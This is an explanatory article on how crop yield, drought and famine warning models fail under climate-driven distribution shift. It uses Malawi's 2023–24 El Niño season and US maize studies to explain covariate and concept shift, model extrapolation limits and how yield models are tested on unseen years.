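# Distribution shift in crop yield, drought and famine warning models under a changing climate

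## How harvest, drought and famine forecasts are made

Crop yield, drought and famine warning models estimate, weeks or months ahead, how much food a region will grow and how many of its people will go hungry. Governments use the estimates to plan grain imports, aid agencies to decide where to send food, and insurers to settle drought policies. The methods range from simulations of a growing plant to panels of analysts, but almost all rely on records of past seasons, and climate change is producing seasons unlike those in the records. Statisticians call this problem distribution shift, meaning any difference between the conditions in which people build a model and those in which they use it.

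A hunger forecast comes at the end of a chain. Weather data feed a drought index, drought and weather data feed a yield forecast, and the expected harvest becomes one of several inputs to a projection of hunger, on which someone then decides whether to spend money. Errors can pass from one link to the next. Malawi's 2023–24 growing season left a record at every link. Maize supplies two-thirds of the country's calories and nine in ten farming households grow it, as De Weerdt (2024) explained in *Malawi's harvest of maize—its staple food—may fall by 22.5% this year*. That season coincided with a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the eastern Pacific that tends to bring dry weather to southern Africa. (Another El Niño has since put Malawi on the list of hunger hotspots that two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP), issued in November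 2026, according to allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots* (2026).)

### From rainfall to a drought index

Rain gauges are too sparse in much of Africa to map rainfall on their own. Forecasters therefore use CHIRPS, a dataset that the Climate Hazards Center at the University of California, Santa Barbara, builds by blending satellite images with gauge readings. Full CHIRPS estimates for January arrive in mid-February, according to Agrilinks, an online hub for agricultural development. A preliminary version, which uses only the stations that report automatically, is available within two days of the end of each five-day period. A third product adds a weather forecast of about 15 days from a physical simulation of the atmosphere.

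WFP's *Southern Africa Seasonal Monitor #3* (2024), dated 27 February, used these data to follow the season. Across the south of the region the rains started late, picked up in December and January, and then almost stopped just as most crops reached the stages when they are most sensitive to water shortage. Parts of Malawi received less than a fifth of their normal February rain, and some areas had their second-driest February since 1981. Satellite measures of green vegetation were still above average in many of the areas hit by the dry spell, because plants that have had good early rain take time to fade, so an analyst who looked only at the vegetation map that month could have missed the drought.

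A drought index turns a rainfall total into a statement about how unusual it is. The most common one, the Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI), expresses rainfall as standard deviations from what is normal for that place and season. The calculation starts from a reference period, the past years that define normal. The analyst fits a curve F to the rainfall totals of those years, finds where this year's total r falls on the curve, and converts that position to the matching point on a standard bell curve:

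SPI = Φ⁻¹(F(r))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. An SPI of −1 means a season drier than about 84 percent of those expected from the reference period, and −2 means drier than about 98 percent. The index is a statistical conversion that uses no crop data or machine learning. On WFP's three-month SPI, southern Malawi was abnormally dry. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) also issues the index. *Southern Africa* (2024), a map from the Commission's humanitarian aid department, DG ECHO, sorts the JRC's values for January to March into seven classes from extremely dry to extremely wet.

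### From drought to harvest

Forecasters use several kinds of model to estimate harvests from weather. A crop simulation steps through the season, comparing the water a crop needs with the water the soil can supply. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded service that publishes expert projections of hunger, uses a simple model of this kind, the Water Requirement Satisfaction Index, which gives the water a crop obtained as a percentage of what it needed. A regression fits an equation to past seasons without simulating the crop, estimating, for example, how many kilograms per hectare are lost for each extra week without rain. A machine-learned model also learns from past seasons, but an algorithm searches for the relationship among many inputs at once, including combinations that nobody specified beforehand.

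NASA Harvest, the US space agency's food security programme, runs GEOCIF, the machine-learning model that Malawi's agriculture ministry received in 2024. EO Handbook's *In Season Yield Forecasting for Decision Making in Malawi* describes how the system converts satellite data on vegetation, rainfall, soil moisture, temperature and evaporation into indicators of average conditions and of extremes such as heat waves and droughts. An ensemble of models then relates those indicators to each region's past yields. The system forecasts each district's yield, with a range of uncertainty, two to three months before harvest. The ministry received the forecasts monthly and used them to check its own crop survey, which relies on field work.

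FAO published the early April forecasts in *El Niño-linked drought to cause cereal production declines* (2024). GEOCIF predicted 1.19 tonnes of maize per hectare for Nsanje, in the far south, or 61 percent of the median of the last five officially reported years. For Lilongwe, in the centre, it predicted slightly more than the median. FAO also reported the result of a much cruder statistical method, which grouped the seasons from 1990 to 2023 by El Niño strength and cereal output and placed 2024 in a group of poor years that includes 1992 and 2016.

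All such models need past data. Frank Davenport of the Climate Hazards Center, who builds machine-learned yield forecasts for FEWS NET, says in Button's *Machine learning "opens up new avenues" for crop yield forecasting* (2024) that training takes at least 10 years of data and preferably 20 or 30. A record of that length contains few strong El Niño seasons. In January 2024, De Weerdt forecast a fall of 22.5 percent, using the average effect of seven El Niño years. A month later, FEWS NET's *Rainfall deficits likely to reduce crop production and maintain food insecurity* (2024) assumed a maize harvest more than 30 percent below the five-year average, which is also how it described the El Niño harvest of 2015–16. Xinhua's *4.2 million Malawians face hunger, report shows* (2024) reported a harvest of 2.9 million tonnes, down 17 percent from 3.5 million in 2023. These percentages can't be used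 to rank the forecasts, because Tropical Cyclone Freddy had already reduced the 2023 crop, so a fall measured from it looks smaller than one measured from a five-year average.

### From harvest to hunger

Prices, wages, imports, aid and conflict all affect whether a poor harvest leads to hunger, and human analysts take over from models at this stage. They share a common scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which a partnership of governments and non-governmental agencies devised. The table combines the household descriptions in FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* with the malnutrition rates in USAID's *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) Explainer for Acute Food Insecurity* (2023).

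| Phase | Situation of a household | Acute malnutrition expected in the area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Meets food and other needs without unusual or unsustainable measures | Below 5% |
| 2 Stressed | Has just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–10% |
| 3 Crisis | Has gaps in its food, or avoids them only by using up essential assets or other crisis measures | 10–15% |
| 4 Emergency | Has large gaps in its food, or narrows them only by emergency measures | 15–30% |
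| 5 Catastrophe or Famine | Has an extreme lack of food even after trying every means of coping | 30% or more |

An area's phase is the most severe one that at least 20 percent of its people have reached or passed. If 8 percent of a district's people are in Phase 4 (Emergency) and 15 percent are in Phase 3, then 23 percent are in Phase 3 or worse, so the map shows Phase 3 and the people in Emergency do not appear on it. Phase 5 is called "Catastrophe" for a household and "Famine" for an area. According to IPC (2025), an area is in Famine when at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 are dying each day. Analysts may classify a famine on "reasonable evidence" when clear evidence supports two of the thresholds and the third has probably been crossed. Since deaths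 are part of the definition, a current classification of Famine confirms a disaster already under way, and warning has to come from projections.

IPC is also the name of the process that produces official classifications. Analysts from government, UN agencies and charities meet in a country, weigh the evidence and have to agree. In Malawi, the government-led Malawi Vulnerability Assessment Committee runs the analysis. FEWS NET uses the same scale and many of the same protocols, but its own analysts decide without waiting for partners to agree, and it calls the result "IPC-compatible". Every four months, its analysts project eight months ahead. FEWS NET's *How We Make Projections* sets out eight steps: define the area and period, classify the present situation, write down assumptions about rain, prices and so on, work out how these affect poor households' income and then their food, classify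 households, classify the area, and list events that would change the projection. The result is a single "most likely" scenario.

FEWS NET and the IPC also treat food aid differently. FEWS NET's maps still put an exclamation mark on places that would probably be at least one phase worse without aid. The IPC dropped the mark in version 3.0 of its manual, according to FEWS NET's *Mozambique Food Security Outlook February to September 2024* (2024).

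IPC and FEWS NET produced different numbers for Malawi. In July 2024, IPC (2024) estimated that 5.7 million people would be in Phase 3 or worse between October 2024 and March 2025, the lean season when last year's food runs out. FEWS NET (2024) had expected 3 to 4 million for October to January, and in October FEWS NET (2024) raised its peak estimate to between 4 and 4.99 million for January to March. Some of the gap may come from the different months, but the forecasting process also matters.

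FEWS NET uses machine learning for yields and for cleaning data, while its analysts make the projections, as Button (2026) reports in *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*. Researchers also use it to forecast the phases directly. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a district would be in Phase 3 or worse three, six and nine months later, using past IPC and FEWS NET classifications as training labels. These models learn to predict expert classifications, which may differ from actual hunger.

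Those three, six and nine months are lead times, meaning how far ahead of an event a forecast is issued. allAfrica's *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* (2026) reported that in November 2026 FEWS NET projected Emergency conditions in parts of northern Ethiopia for early 2027, which leaves a few months at most to move food. A longer lead time gives agencies more time to act, but the forecast then relies on fewer observations and more assumptions. In Malawi, the February projection relied on an assumed harvest, which IPC analysts could replace with the actual harvest by July.

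### From projection to money

On 23 March 2024, before the July figures were available, Malawi's President Lazarus Chakwera declared a state of disaster in 23 of the country's 28 districts. He acted on a preliminary assessment that the weather had affected 749,000 hectares, or 44 percent of the national crop area, according to allAfrica (2024). The declaration was a political decision based on expert judgement. The African Risk Capacity Group, an African Union agency that sells drought cover to governments, instead uses a rainfall-driven model of losses to decide when a policy pays. On 2 August it paid Malawi $11.2 million, which African Development Bank (2024) said would provide food for about 235,000 households and cash for 118,000.

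The larger response depended on donors, and an accurate warning would not have made up the shortfall in funding. The UN launched an appeal in July, using the IPC figures. According to Humanitarian Action, the UN's site for such appeals, by October the agencies responsible for food had reached 86,000 of the 2.4 million people they had meant to feed, under 4 percent, and lacked two-thirds of the money they needed for 2024.

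### What can shift

Let x stand for a model's inputs, such as rain, heat and prices, and y for the outcome, such as a district's yield or IPC phase. The probability of seeing a given pair together splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of season occurs. P(y|x) describes the outcomes to expect from a given kind of season, such as the spread of yields after a dry February. A forecasting model estimates P(y|x) from past seasons.

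Stationarity is the assumption that the statistics of the past also describe the present and future. Forecasters assume this whenever they reason from "analogue years", which FEWS NET's glossary defines as past years that share key characteristics with the current one. For example, the average maize yield over seven El Niño years is a sound forecast for the eighth only if El Niño still affects maize as it did in those years.

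In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs such as weather, P(x), changes, but the distribution of yields for given inputs, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a district harvests 1 tonne per hectare in dry years and 2 in normal ones, and one year in five is dry. Its average yield is 1.8 tonnes. If two years in five become dry, the average falls to 1.6, but a model that predicts 1 tonne after a dry season and 2 after a normal one is still correct. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. If fertiliser becomes unaffordable and every yield drops by a fifth, the district harvests 0.8 tonnes in dry years and 1.6 in normal ones, so the same model is wrong every year even though the weather has not changed.

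Something close to this happened in Malawi in 2023–24. According to FEWS NET's February report, the price of a 50-kilogram bag of unsubsidised fertiliser rose from around 20,000 to over 80,000 kwacha in two years, while the government cut the number of farmers receiving subsidised supplies from 2.5 million to 1.5 million. The same rain could therefore be expected to grow less maize. The link between harvest and hunger also changed. In January 2024 a day's wage in the south barely bought one kilogram of maize, down from three to five kilograms a year earlier. This would be concept shift for a model that forecast hunger from rainfall alone, but covariate shift for a model with wages and maize prices among its inputs, because the change would have appeared in those inputs.

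Changes in record-keeping can also produce concept shift, because the recorded outcome y can change even when hunger does not. According to *New Global Report on Food Crises, 2026* (2026), Uganda's move from FEWS NET's classification to the IPC's alone added 3.3 million people to its Phase 3 count.

Climate change first alters P(x), the distribution of a model's inputs. Machefer and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that it is making extreme weather more frequent and more intense. The link to warming is clearest for heat. Toreti, Bavera and colleagues (2024) reported for the JRC that average temperatures in southern Africa during the 2023–24 season reached record highs for the period since 1960. Changes in rainfall are harder to attribute to warming. World Weather Attribution, a research group that estimates the influence of climate change on particular weather events, concluded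 that El Niño, not human-caused warming, was the main driver of the 2024 drought. Daily Maverick (2024), reporting on the study, added that El Niño years should become more frequent as the climate warms.

Extrapolation means predicting for input values outside the range seen in training. In 2024, most of Zambia and Zimbabwe had their driest February since 1981, so a yield model trained on February rainfall from the earlier years of that period had no example of what so little rain does to maize there. Covariate shift does no harm to a model that has P(y|x) right everywhere, but when a real model extrapolates, there is no data from past seasons to support its estimate of P(y|x).

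Many cases mix the two kinds. Button (2026) gives the example of a hunger model trained in the Horn of Africa, with its herders and repeated droughts, and then applied in Latin America, where people may depend on coffee or mining wages. Both the inputs and their effects on hunger differ between the two regions.

A model is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its forecast probabilities imply. If it gives each of a hundred districts a 30 percent chance of reaching Phase 3, about thirty should reach it. Concept shift can spoil calibration even when the inputs look normal. A model fitted to years when a day's wage bought several kilograms of maize might still give each district a 30 percent chance after the wage's purchasing power has collapsed, and fifty could reach Phase 3.

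## Why yield models fail outside the weather they learned from

A small rise in temperature can push a model's inputs far outside the range it was trained on. Agronomists measure harmful heat in degree-days, which combine how far the temperature rises above a threshold with how long it stays there. Thirty full days at 32 °C add up to 60 degree-days above a 30 °C threshold, and warming those days by 2 °C doubles the total to 120. If a model's training data come from cooler seasons and include no harvest at 120 degree-days, its forecast at that level depends largely on its mathematical form.

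### Beyond the hottest season on record

The following example is invented. A district harvests 10 tonnes of maize per hectare in a season with no degree-days above 30 °C, and each degree-day costs it 0.05 tonnes. With D for the number of degree-days:

yield = 10 − 0.05 × D

The training seasons are spread evenly from 0 to 60 degree-days, so their yields fall from 10 tonnes to 7. The new season has 120 degree-days, and its true yield is 4 tonnes.

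| Model | Behaviour beyond 60 degree-days | Forecast at 120 (t/ha) | Error (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | Repeats the mean of its outermost leaf, which covers 50 to 60 | 7.25 | +3.25 |
| Linear regression | Continues its line | 4.0 | 0 |
| Neural network, ReLU type, final slope −0.03 | Continues its last segment | 5.2 | +1.2 |
| Neural network, ReLU type, final slope −0.07 | Continues its last segment | 2.8 | −1.2 |
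| Neural network, tanh type | Levels off | about 7 | about +3 |

A regression tree sorts seasons by yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were more than 50 degree-days, and predicts the mean yield of the group, or leaf, in which a season ends up. Seasons with 51 and 500 degree-days end up in the same leaf. A random forest, a machine-learned model that averages many trees, has the same limit, and Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, show why. Each forecast is a weighted average of the training yields Y₁ to Yₙ, with weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to one:

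Ŷ = Σ wᵢYᵢ, so min(Y) ≤ Ŷ ≤ max(Y)

A random forest therefore cannot forecast a harvest worse than the worst in its training data. *Coupling Machine Learning and Crop Modeling Improves Crop Yield Prediction* (2020) held out the US drought year 2012 and found that a random forest's average bias was about half of that year's average yield.

The linear regression is exactly right only because the example assumes that yield falls in a straight line as degree-days increase. Suppose instead that the damage doubles to 0.1 tonnes per degree-day above 80 degree-days. The yield at 120 is then 2 tonnes, half the regression's forecast of 4. Seasons between 0 and 60 degree-days look identical in both cases, so we could not tell the two apart from any number of such seasons. The regression also predicts negative yields above 200 degree-days. Modellers often avoid this by fitting the logarithm of yield,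 so that each degree-day removes a fixed percentage.

Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2014), in *Corn Production Shocks in 2012 and Beyond*, fitted a regression of this kind, without machine learning, to US county maize yields from 1950 to 2011 and applied it to the 2012 heat wave. Each degree-day above 29 °C lowered yields by about 0.6 percent. The eastern counties normally had a production-weighted average of 33 such degree-days, but in 2012 some of the most productive counties had up to 100 more than usual, enough to cut their expected yield by about 45 percent. The regression predicted total production 14.4 percent below trend, only 3.4 percent higher than the actual total.

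That is a good result, but 2012 was an easier test than it may seem. The eastern counties as a whole had more extreme heat in 1988, so the training data already contained a comparable season. Whether 2012 counts as extrapolation depends on a model's inputs. *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought* (Gupta, Ming and Mohler, 2026) used 16 weather variables and placed the drought outside the historical range. The more variables a model has, the more likely it is that some of them will fall outside their past range in any given year.

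How a neural network behaves outside its training data depends partly on its activation, the simple function each unit applies to its input. The common ReLU activation turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU network with one input has a graph made of straight segments. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved for an idealised two-layer ReLU network that predictions approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with networks of various depths, this happened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

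Small errors near the edge of the training data grow as the weather moves further outside it. Between 50 and 60 degree-days, the two ReLU networks in the invented example miss the true yield by at most 0.2 tonnes, and ordinary variation between seasons would hide an error that small. At 120 degree-days, their forecasts differ by 2.4 tonnes. Far from the training data, forecasts from tanh networks instead tend towards a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022).

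Tabular foundation models, the newest family, are neural networks that developers train in advance on very many tables, most of them artificial, to make predictions from a new table without further training. Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, 2026) gave four of them 200 noise-free points from a fading oscillation. All four followed the curve inside the sampled range and flattened to a constant within about half a cycle outside it. CatBoost, a method that adds up many small trees, held its last value. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) found that one of these models, TabPFN, stays close to the mean of its training outcomes as inputs move away from the data. In the invented district that mean is 8.5 tonnes, a worse forecast than the tree's.

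TabPFN v2.5 did better on the tables in *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which were generated from 114 exact calculations. Each model was trained on the rows with smaller answers and tested on the rows with the largest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 matches always guessing the mean of the test answers, TabPFN's median score on the 100 simpler calculations was 0.76. Four tree methods scored below −3, and a plain quadratic equation scored 0.94. Harvest records are noisy and no known formula generates them, so the ranking may not carry over to crops.

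More seasons from the familiar range do little to improve a forecast at 120 degree-days. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted a small ReLU network to the curve x². Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error inside the range about eightfold, because the network could place its bends more accurately. Beyond the last bend, though, its output was still a straight line. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised the number of rows per table from 128 to 2,048. TabPFN v2.5's share of exact answers rose from 39.5 to 62 percent on rows drawn at random, but only from 7.8 to 8.2 percent on those with the largest answers. A few seasons near 120 degree-days would help far more, even with the tree.

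### Yields that keep rising

Better seed and farming also push yields out of their old range. Zhao, Tack and colleagues (2025) report in *Concurrent improvements in maize yield and drought resistance through breeding advances* that maize yields in US trials rose by about 0.15 tonnes per hectare a year between 2000 and 2020. Forecasters usually separate this slow rise from the effect of the weather by detrending. They fit a line or smooth curve to a region's yields over the years, subtract it, and train the weather model on the remainder, called the yield anomaly. To make a forecast, they extend the line or curve by a year and add the predicted anomaly. Berry and colleagues instead estimated the trend and the weather effects together in one equation, which serves the same purpose.

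A tree model trained on raw yields cannot follow a rising trend, because it cannot forecast a yield above the highest in its training data. When Zhang and colleagues predicted county maize yields in Iowa for 2015, a random forest's typical error was slightly more than 10 percent larger than a linear regression's. They blamed the rising trend and the occasional season hotter and drier than any in the training data. Adding the year as an input doesn't help, since every future year falls into the same leaf as the latest training years. At the rate of gain in the US trials, such a model would fall another 0.75 tonnes behind in five years. Kovak reports in *Are U.S. Crop Yields Declining?* that the US Department of Agriculture forecast record maize and soybean yields in September 2025, which a random forest trained on past national yields could not have done for either crop.

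Detrending removes this ceiling, but the forecaster still has to extrapolate the trend. Berry and colleagues tried trend curves of differing flexibility. With the least flexible curve, the forecast of total 2012 production was 3.4 percent too high. With two more flexible curves, the error was 8.8 and 10.2 percent, and in one version that also included a separate effect for each year, it reached 36.9 percent. But the estimated damage from the weather stayed between 13.1 and 14.7 percent. A flexible curve's direction depends heavily on the last few seasons, so a run of unusually good or bad harvests at the end of the record can distort the forecast.

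Longer records help here. When the same researchers used only data from 1979 onwards in a similar model, the error for 2012 was 8 percent. Records of any length are less useful if the trend changes, for example because farmers can no longer afford fertiliser.

The units used for yield anomalies matter too. If drought always destroys a third of the crop, a district that lost 2 tonnes in a dry year when it normally harvested 6 will lose 4 now that it normally harvests 12. A model trained on anomalies in tonnes would average the old and new losses and understate the next one. Anomalies in percent avoid this error, provided that drought does destroy a constant share.

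### New combinations of familiar weather

A season can combine conditions in a way no earlier season did, even if none of them sets a record on its own. Climate scientists call damaging combinations compound extremes, and France's poor wheat harvest of 2016 followed one. In the US Midwest, springs are becoming wetter while summers and early autumns become drier, according to *Drought imprints on crops can reduce yield loss*. A model whose only rainfall input is the season's total could treat a year with a wet spring and a dry summer as normal, even though the crop runs short of water when it needs it most.

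In a second invented example, a field yields 10 tonnes in normal years, 8 in hot years with enough rain and 8 in dry years with mild temperatures. In a hot, dry year it yields only 5, because plants short of water cannot cool themselves by evaporation. The training data include the first three kinds of year but not the fourth. A tree that splits first on heat forecasts 8 tonnes for a hot, dry year, because none of its hot years was dry and splitting them by rainfall would not have improved its fit. A regression that adds the two effects subtracts 2 tonnes for heat and 2 for drought, and forecasts 6. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks, which may extrapolate wrongly when some combinations of inputs are missing from the data, even if the true relationship is linear.

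In US data, there is only weak evidence that heat and drought together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. When Berry and colleagues added a term for the interaction of heat and rain, it was not statistically significant, and the predicted loss for 2012 rose only from 18.5 to 18.8 percent. Ortiz-Bobea, Knippenberg and Chambers (2018), in *Growing climatic sensitivity of U.S. agriculture linked to technological change*, also found that such terms added almost nothing in most regions. Hot American summers tend to be dry, so the temperature data may already capture much of drought's effect. Neither result is much help in predicting the effect of combinations of heat and drought that are missing from the record.

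More data would solve this problem in principle, but the number of possible combinations of weather extremes grows much faster than the number of seasons. *Probabilistic Crop Yields Forecasts With Spatio-Temporal Conditional Copula Using Extreme Weather Covariates* (2025) used 73 seasons of Canadian wheat yields, from 1950 to 2022. It had 28 candidate indices of extreme weather, too many to fit at once to so short a series. Those indices form 378 pairs, even without counting the growth stage at which each extreme occurs.

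### The same weather, a different harvest

In all the cases so far, the crop's response to weather stays fixed and the model's estimate of it is incomplete. Under concept shift the response itself changes, and there is good evidence that this has happened to American maize. *Greater sensitivity to drought accompanies maize yield increase in the US Midwest*, a 2014 study led by David Lobell of Stanford University, reported that maize had become more sensitive to dry air between 1995 and 2012. The study measured dryness by vapour pressure deficit, the gap between the moisture that air holds and the most it could hold. It used more than a million records from Iowa, Illinois and Indiana, according to the University of Hawaii. Yields rose at every level of stress, but less in bad conditions than in good ones. The team attributed this to farmers sowing more densely.

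According to Stanford University's *U.S. corn yields growing more vulnerable to heat and drought*, Lobell expected 15 percent of the crop to be lost within 50 years if sensitivity stayed the same, and up to 30 percent if it kept rising.

Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues found a similar change across Midwestern farming as a whole. They measured productivity, which is farm output divided by all the inputs used to produce it. A summer 2 °C warmer than usual was associated with an 11.3 percent fall in productivity in 1960–1982 and a 29.3 percent fall in 1983–2004. The change came partly from rain-fed cereals and oilseeds becoming more sensitive, and partly from farms shifting from livestock to crops, which rose from about 45 to nearly 60 percent of the region's output by value. A model fitted to the first period would have underestimated the later damage by more than half.

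Later studies disagree about whether maize yields have become more or less sensitive to heat and drought. *Changes in the drought sensitivity of US maize yields*, published in 2020, compared soils within the same county and found that the sensitivity of yields to how much water the soil can store had increased by 55 percent since 1999. Raghuram and Coffel (2025), in *Drivers of Spatial Variability in Corn Yield Sensitivity to Heat*, found that sensitivity to extreme heat had risen over six decades. But Choe and Goodwin (2026), in *Have Technological Advances Reduced Yield Sensitivity to Extreme Temperature and Drought?*, used county yields for 1950–2024 and found that maize became less sensitive to heat and drought after 2003, when seed companies began selling maize with a genetic trait that resists rootworm.

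Zhao and colleagues also found that drought resistance improved, using 92,096 trial results covering 12,847 hybrids at 63 rain-fed sites. They predicted that the drier air that comes with 1 °C of warming would cut yields by 25 percent for hybrids from 2000–2006 and by 16 percent for those from 2014–2020. The improvement came entirely in the weeks when the grain fills, with no significant change before flowering.

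Some of the disagreement may come from measuring losses in tonnes or in percentages. If an old variety falls from 6 tonnes to 4 in a drought and a new one from 12 to 9, the loss has grown from 2 tonnes to 3 but shrunk from 33 to 25 percent. The studies also use different data. Trials compare known hybrids under controlled management, whereas county averages also reflect farmers' choices of density, soil and sowing date. Trials are therefore better evidence that breeding has made the plant hardier, though county averages are closer to what a forecaster will face. Choe and Goodwin obtained similar results with any break year from 2001 to 2005, which supports a change in that period but does not show that one kind of seed caused it.

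Outside the United States, farmers have switched to both slower- and faster-maturing maize. In China, they moved to maize that takes an average of eight days longer to mature. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Growing sensitivity of maize to water scarcity under climate change*, found that this offset much of the harm from warming but left the crop more sensitive to water shortage. In Malawi, a switch to faster-maturing maize caused errors in a drought insurance model that still assumed the older type. Sensitivity to dry heat can also change differently within one crop and country. Dry heat has done less damage to US winter wheat over time and more to spring wheat, according to *Extreme Dry‐Heat Climate Impacts on Greenhouse Gas Emission Intensity in Wheat Production*.

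Sowing dates affect how yield responds to a given month's weather, even when the plant itself is the same. According to Berry and colleagues, heat does the most damage to American maize about 30 to 40 percent of the way through the growing season, and the worst heat of 2012 came within that window, in July. Their first regression ignored timing and summed the weather from March to August. The predicted loss rose from 14.4 to 18.5 percent when they used actual planting and harvest dates, though on a smaller set of counties, and to 21 percent or more when they also let the effect of heat vary over the season. If farmers sow three weeks earlier, the same July heat hits an older crop. This is concept shift for a model that uses weather by calendar month, but covariate shift for one that uses weather by growth stage. *The impact of abnormal temperatures on crop yields in Italy* (2026) reports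 that most statistical yield models still overlook timing, and cites US research showing that changing planting dates could substantially reduce the losses expected from warming.

Irrigation makes crops less sensitive to heat, so Berry and colleagues left the heavily irrigated western counties out of their regression. But irrigation protects crops only while there is enough water, and Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues warn that their results may understate the West's exposure to multi-year droughts. A record of stable irrigated yields could therefore be a poor guide to future yields.

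Carbon dioxide is harder to handle because its concentration rises almost every year, so each new season lies slightly outside the training range. Chamber and open-field experiments find that it gives crops a modest boost, as Schlenker (2025) explains in *When heat beats CO₂*. A smooth time trend absorbs that boost along with the gains from better seed, and national yield records alone cannot separate the two. Schlenker and a colleague instead linked year-to-year fluctuations in satellite readings of carbon dioxide to yields in individual US counties.

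### More rows and more seasons

Large datasets can contain less varied weather than their size suggests. Berry and colleagues fitted their regression to 115,205 county records, but these came from only 62 seasons, and neighbouring counties share much of their weather. Finer satellite images add more rows but no new droughts. Hotter regions can supply temperatures missing from cooler regions' records, as the southern counties did for the Midwest in that dataset, but their crops may respond differently because farmers there chose other varieties and sowing dates.

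Older seasons pose a similar problem. Extending the training data back to the 1950s adds extremes, but maize responded to them differently then. Under this kind of concept shift, more data of the same kind can make a forecast worse. Records of the variety, sowing density and planting date in each field would help more, because a model could take them as inputs, but Zhao and colleagues point out that county statistics don't identify the hybrids.

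Farmers and researchers do not know how a new variety will behave in a severe drought until one occurs where they are growing it. By 2016 drought-tolerant hybrids covered more than a fifth of US maize land. *Changes in the drought sensitivity of US maize yields* compared dry years with wet ones to see whether sensitivity had changed, but the result was inconclusive because substantial droughts had been too rare.

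## Tests of yield models on unseen years and regions

Modellers test a yield model by training it on part of the record and comparing its predictions with the harvests in the rest. Many hold back a random fifth or tenth of the data, which usually makes a model look better than it will be in use, because neighbouring counties have nearly the same weather in any given year.

### What each kind of test measures

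Suppose a drought cuts yields by about 3 tonnes per hectare in each of 100 neighbouring counties. A random split puts about 80 of them in the training data and 20 in the test data. The model can learn the drought's effect from the 80 and then predict the other 20 quite well, but a forecaster working during the drought doesn't yet have that year's harvest data for any of the 100.

Leaving out a whole drought year removes all of that year's records from the training data, so the model has to predict yields in the drought from other seasons. Leaving out a region tests the model on a place whose harvests it wasn't trained on, although the training data may include neighbouring regions' harvests from the same year. The hardest test leaves out both, so the model trains on some regions up to a certain year and predicts a different region in the next. Modellers can also run a walk-forward test, for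 example by training on data up to 2015, predicting 2016, then adding 2016 to the training data and predicting 2017. This is closest to what a forecasting agency does, since the model never trains on seasons after the one it predicts.

Most of the studies below report a score called R². With y for the actual yields, ŷ for the predictions and ȳ for the average of the actual yields in the test data:

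R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average yield ȳ for every county, and negative for a worse one. Nobody knows ȳ before the harvest, so a model with a slightly negative R² may still beat every forecast that was available at the time. It therefore helps to compare a model with a baseline that a forecaster could have used, such as each county's past average or its trend extended by a year.

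R² also depends on what varies in the test data. If the data cover a single year, all the variation is between places, and a model can score well by predicting higher yields in counties with good soil.

### The 2012 drought as a test year

Gupta and colleagues trained several machine-learning models on county maize yields in the US Corn Belt from 1980 to 2011 and tested them on 2012. The models received summaries of the weather from April to early November and each county's earlier yields. Because the weather data run to harvest, the test measures how well the models estimate yields from known weather, with no lead time.

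VITA, a transformer neural network pretrained on weather data, had the highest R², at 0.56. Lasso, a linear regression that drops unhelpful inputs, scored 0.41, followed by two tree methods, gradient boosting at 0.22 and a random forest at 0.14. Extreme Lasso, a variant that penalises large errors more heavily and might have been expected to suit a drought, scored only 0.05. The typical errors (root mean square errors) were 1.7 tonnes per hectare for VITA, 2.0 for Lasso and 2.4 for the random forest.

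The researchers also trained a Lasso on a random 80 percent of the 2012 counties and tested it on the other 20 percent. It scored 0.79, with a typical error of 1.2 tonnes. They treat this as an upper bound for the other models. The result also shows how much a random split can overstate how well a model predicts yields in a drought, because the same kind of regression scored almost twice as high when it could learn from other counties' harvests in the drought year.

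The direction of the models' errors is harder to establish. The researchers define bias as actual yield minus predicted yield, so a positive figure means the forecasts were too low. The random forest's bias is +19.3 bushels per acre, or 1.2 tonnes per hectare. The forest therefore predicted a worse harvest than the drought produced, which is surprising for a model trained only on milder seasons. The sign may be reversed in the results. Alternatively, because the researchers chose not to detrend the yields, the forest may have matched 2012 with hot years in the 1980s, when yields were lower in any weather. If so, its bias would come from its failure to follow rising yields and would be weak evidence of how it handles drought. The published figures fit both explanations, so only the size of the bias is certain.

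For comparison, the researchers tested Lasso, VITA and one other model on 2013, a normal year. The typical errors of Lasso and VITA were 1.5 and 1.3 tonnes, about a quarter smaller than in the 2012 drought. Their R² values, 0.40 and 0.58, were almost the same as in 2012 because R² measures error relative to the spread of yields between counties, which works out at about 2.6 tonnes in 2012 and 1.9 in 2013. A government planning grain imports needs to know the error in tonnes. The researchers did not test the random forest on 2013, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of its poor score was due to the drought.

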